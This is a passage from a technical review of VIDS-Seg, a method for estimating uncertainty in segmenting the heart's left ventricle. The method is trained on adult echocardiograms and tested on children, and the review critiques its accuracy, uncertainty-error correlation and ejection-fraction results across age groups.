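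The training data, EchoNet-Dynamic, contain more than 10,000 ultrasound studies of adults from Stanford. The test data, EchoNet-Pediatric, come from Stanford's children's hospital. Training only on adults is an extreme form of selection bias, because no child could enter the training set. The practice is also common. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) found that children make up less than 1% of patients in the public datasets that give enough information about age, compared with 4% of imaging examinations in seven American healthcare systems. All the children's ultrasound images they found came from EchoNet-Pediatric.

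Networks trained on adults usually do worse on children. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies, and all but two reported a drop in performance. Performance was worst on children aged two and under.

For outlining the ventricle, the shift is mostly covariate shift, because the position of the ventricle's edge in a given image doesn't depend on who the patient is. Tracing habits may still differ between the two hospitals. The type of shift is less clear for other tasks, such as detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Erdman and colleagues trained networks to do this on adults' X-rays and found that false alarms on healthy children were more frequent at younger ages. Children's hearts are larger relative to their chests, so a ratio that suggests disease in an adult can be normal in a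 child. If a network uses only this ratio, $p(y \mid x)$ has changed as well.

### What VIDS-Seg changes

VIDS-Seg starts from a U-Net, a standard segmentation network that compresses an image into coarse features and then expands them to full resolution. This gives each pixel D features. The last layer, a 1×1 convolution, applies the same linear classifier to every pixel's features.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen train the whole U-Net on adult ultrasounds, then freeze everything except this last layer, whose weights they treat as random. With two classes, the layer has 2D + 2 weights, or 130 if D is 64. A whole U-Net has tens of millions, too many for an inference network to output.

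To give the inference network a short description of each image, VIDS-Seg averages every feature over all the pixels. The network receives these averages for the new image, along with their mean and standard deviation across the training images. Averaging can hide local differences. If a feature changes from 0 to 1 on 2% of the pixels, its average changes by only 0.02.

For training, the algorithm draws 40 synthetic environments of 32 images each. All the images are from adults, so the inference network receives no images of children's hearts before the test.

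The energy function also changes. Write ℓ(x, θ) for the log-probability that the network gives to a pixel's label, averaged over the P pixels of an image:

$$\ell(x,\theta)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\log p(y_j\mid x,\theta).$$

The energy is the sum of ℓ over the training images, plus ℓ(x*, θ) for the new image.

Averaging over pixels keeps the energy on the same scale at any resolution, but it also makes the new image count only about as much as a single pixel. At 112 × 112 pixels, the labels in an environment outweigh the new image by about 320 to 1 or 125,000 to 1, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions of the likelihood is right. The new image can then affect only network weights that the training images leave almost entirely undetermined.

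The formula also does not specify which labels $y_j$ to use for the new image. Summing over both labels, as in the original VIDS, favours weights that give predictions near 50%, so it would tend to make predictions on a new image less confident. Weighting each label by its predicted probability gives −0.69 for a pixel at 50% and −0.20 for one at 95%. This favours weights that give confident predictions, as BACS does, and would tend to make predictions on a new image more confident.

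### Accuracy by age

Fischer and Özkan Elsen compared VIDS-Seg with an ensemble of ten U-Nets and with PHiSeg, a network that draws several plausible outlines and was designed for images on which experts disagree. They tested all three on 5,796 segmentations, two per video, including 304 from infants under one year old.

Accuracy here is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 85, the score is 0.85. All three methods scored about 0.84 to 0.85 on infants and above 0.90 in each of the four older age groups.

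Fischer and Özkan Elsen conclude that infants fall outside the training distribution, and treat all older children as close to it. But they chose this group after seeing the errors, and an input can be hard without being unfamiliar. Reddy, Lopez and colleagues (2023), who released the children's data, had trained a network on children of all ages in *Video-Based Deep Learning for Automated Assessment of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*. That network also did worst on infants, with a Dice score of 0.86 on the same view of the heart, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for older children.

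The two studies used different networks and test sets, so the comparison is rough, but training on children seems to raise the infants' score by only a point or two. Infants' hearts may be harder to outline, or infants may have been too rare even in the children's data, where they made up 169 of 3,176 ultrasound studies. One could check directly by measuring how far each age group's features lie from those of adults, without using the errors.

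### Matching uncertainty to errors

For every pixel, Fischer and Özkan Elsen compute the entropy of the average predicted probability, which gives an uncertainty map. The error map is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the expert's outline, which is large where the network gave the correct label a low probability. They then calculate the normalized cross-correlation (NCC) of the two maps:

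$$\mathrm{NCC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{(H_p-\bar H)(E_p-\bar E)}{\sigma_H\,\sigma_E},$$

where $H_p$ and $E_p$ are the uncertainty and error at pixel p, and the bars and σs are their means and standard deviations over the image. A value of 1 means that the two maps rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

If four pixels have errors of 0, 0, 0 and 1, uncertainties of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. With uncertainties of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, the correlation is −0.33.

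The table gives the average correlation before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on adults.

| Method | Infants: before | Infants: after | Older children: before | Older children: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| PHiSeg | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

VIDS-Seg does best in every column, and its lead over the ensemble is statistically significant in both age groups, with and without scaling. The reported p-values and effect sizes imply that the test for infants covered only about 50 patients, although there were 304 segmentations.

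Fischer and Özkan Elsen attribute the lead to a posterior that widens when the input is novel. If that were the main reason, the lead should be larger for infants than for older children, but it is slightly smaller (0.13 against 0.15 before scaling, and 0.08 against 0.11 after). VIDS-Seg may instead place its uncertainty better on all hearts. Results for adults who were not in the training data would help settle this, but the paper does not give them.

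The correlation also does not show whether a method becomes less certain about infants. Halving every uncertainty in the four-pixel example leaves the correlation at 0.58, so a network could be far too confident about every infant and still have a high correlation. The paper does not report average uncertainty by age group or how much predictions vary across the sampled weights, although both could be computed from the 20 draws for each image.

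Temperature scaling tripled PHiSeg's correlation for infants, even though scaling the average probability does not change the order of the pixels by entropy. The correlation therefore depends on how the uncertainty values are spread as well as on where they are high. Fischer and Özkan Elsen argue that VIDS-Seg's lead after scaling must come from better placed uncertainty, but spread could explain part of it too. Comparing the pixels by rank would remove the effect of spread.

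Differences in training may also explain the improvement. The ensemble's networks and VIDS-Seg's U-Net were all trained with a mixture of cross-entropy and a Dice loss, but VIDS-Seg's last layer was then trained for another 30 passes with cross-entropy and the prior. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities at each pixel, while the Dice loss mainly rewards overlap. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary U-Net with cross-entropy alone might produce some of the same improvement, and this control would take little compute.

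Both noise in the labels and disagreement among the sampled weights raise entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that the weights disagree, although the paper assumes it does. VIDS-Seg's better maps could come from modeling the noise at blurred edges more realistically, with little contribution from uncertainty about the weights.

### From outlines to ejection fractions

All three methods estimated ejection fractions about equally well for older children. For infants, the average error and the variation between patients were both smallest with VIDS-Seg and largest with PHiSeg. Fischer and Özkan Elsen also tested whether the estimates could identify infants with weak heart function, defined as an ejection fraction below 50%. The AUROC was 0.94 for VIDS-Seg, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg.

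The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. If a third of the 152 infant videos showed weak function, each of the two higher AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.03, or more if several videos came from the same child. The lead over the ensemble could therefore be due to chance, although testing both methods on the same infants makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen suggest that the ejection fraction estimates were better because the uncertainty was better placed. But the calculation averages the ejection fractions from each pair of sampled outlines and does not use the uncertainty maps. More varied outlines change this average only slightly. For example, if the true ejection fraction is 60% and the two volumes have independent random errors of 10%, averaging lowers the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points.

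What matters more is whether the errors in the two frames agree. In the infant with volumes of 10 and 4 millilitres, overestimating both by 10% leaves the ejection fraction at 60%. Underestimating the first by 10% and overestimating the second by 10% lowers it to 51%, close to the cut-off for weak function. Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, derive the general rule,

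$$\sigma_{\mathrm{EF}} \approx (1-\mathrm{EF})\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where σ is the typical relative error in each volume and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. For a typical segmentation network on adults, they measured an error of 13.8% in the outlined area and a correlation of 0.52. Treating these as volume errors gives an error of 5.4 percentage points at an ejection fraction of 60%. With independent errors, it would be 7.8.

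Two methods with the same Dice score can therefore produce different ejection fractions. VIDS-Seg may have made more consistent errors across the two frames, and reporting ρ for each method could test this.

The test also excludes patients whose ejection fraction, recalculated from the expert's outline, differed from the reference by more than 5 percentage points. This guards against faulty outlines, but may also remove hearts whose shape makes the volume hard to estimate from the single view that VIDS-Seg uses. Reddy and colleagues' reference values are based on two views.

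### What a clinic could use

A map of where an outline is probably wrong is useful whatever the reason for its accuracy, because a specialist could check the uncertain part of the edge before relying on the ejection fraction. VIDS-Seg gives the best maps of the three methods at all the ages tested, and it needs no labelled images of children.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen also propose an alarm that would send a scan to an expert when its entropy exceeds a threshold. The alarm depends on the overall level of uncertainty, which their correlation does not measure. They accept that the method may need further calibration before it could serve as an alarm on its own. A suitable test would rank all the children's scans by average entropy and count how many of the worst outlines are near the top.

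The alarm should also outperform a simple rule based on age. Fischer and Özkan Elsen assume that the model's input does not indicate that the patient is an infant, but hospital staff usually know this. Sending every scan of a child under one to an expert would cover all the infants while referring only 5% of the test images. An uncertainty estimate would be more useful than this rule if it could identify which infants' scans have poor outlines, or find poor outlines in older children's scans.

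### Uncertainty for other under-represented patients

Researchers can measure how uncertainty changes in a new group of patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) trained five networks on different bootstrap samples from one study of older people and tested them on 300 patients from another. Accuracy, averaged over the three diagnoses, fell from 88% to 75%. The networks' disagreement was 1.2 to 1.5 times as large on the new patients, depending on which measurement they forecast, while the estimated noise changed by less than 10%.

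The disagreement also helped identify individual errors. The most uncertain 30% of records contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses, roughly twice the share expected from a random selection. Experts who reviewed only those records would still miss about 39% of the errors. These networks have no input-conditioned prior, so uncertainty can rise usefully under shift without one. The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the second study lacked six of the cognitive scores, and the researchers filled them in with training averages.

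Average uncertainty can also mislead when groups differ in how ill they are. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, found lower entropy on pictures of skin lesions on darker skin because these included almost no cancers, which are harder to classify. The lower entropy did not mean that the networks worked equally well on darker skin. Infants could show the reverse pattern, with higher uncertainty that might reflect more heart disease, since their ejection fractions vary more than those of older children in Reddy and colleagues' data. Comparing infants and older children with similar ejection fractions would separate the effect of heart disease from that of age.

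A clinic that can label a few scans from the new group could also use them to calibrate conformal ranges. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested conformal ranges for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, calibrating them on all patients together and on each group separately. In 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target, at least one of these methods gave ranges that were too narrow for the high-risk group. On average, coverage was 6.1 percentage points below target for groups defined by genetic risk or severe disease, and on target for demographic groups.

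Calibrating on all patients together fails when one group has unusually large errors. Each group can be calibrated separately if it has enough patients. With n labelled patients from a group, a range as wide as the largest error among them contains the next patient's outcome with probability n/(n + 1), if the patients are exchangeable. Ten infants would give 91%, and 19 would give 95%. The range might be wide because it depends on the largest error, but it would apply to infants even if the network didn't detect that they differ from its training data.
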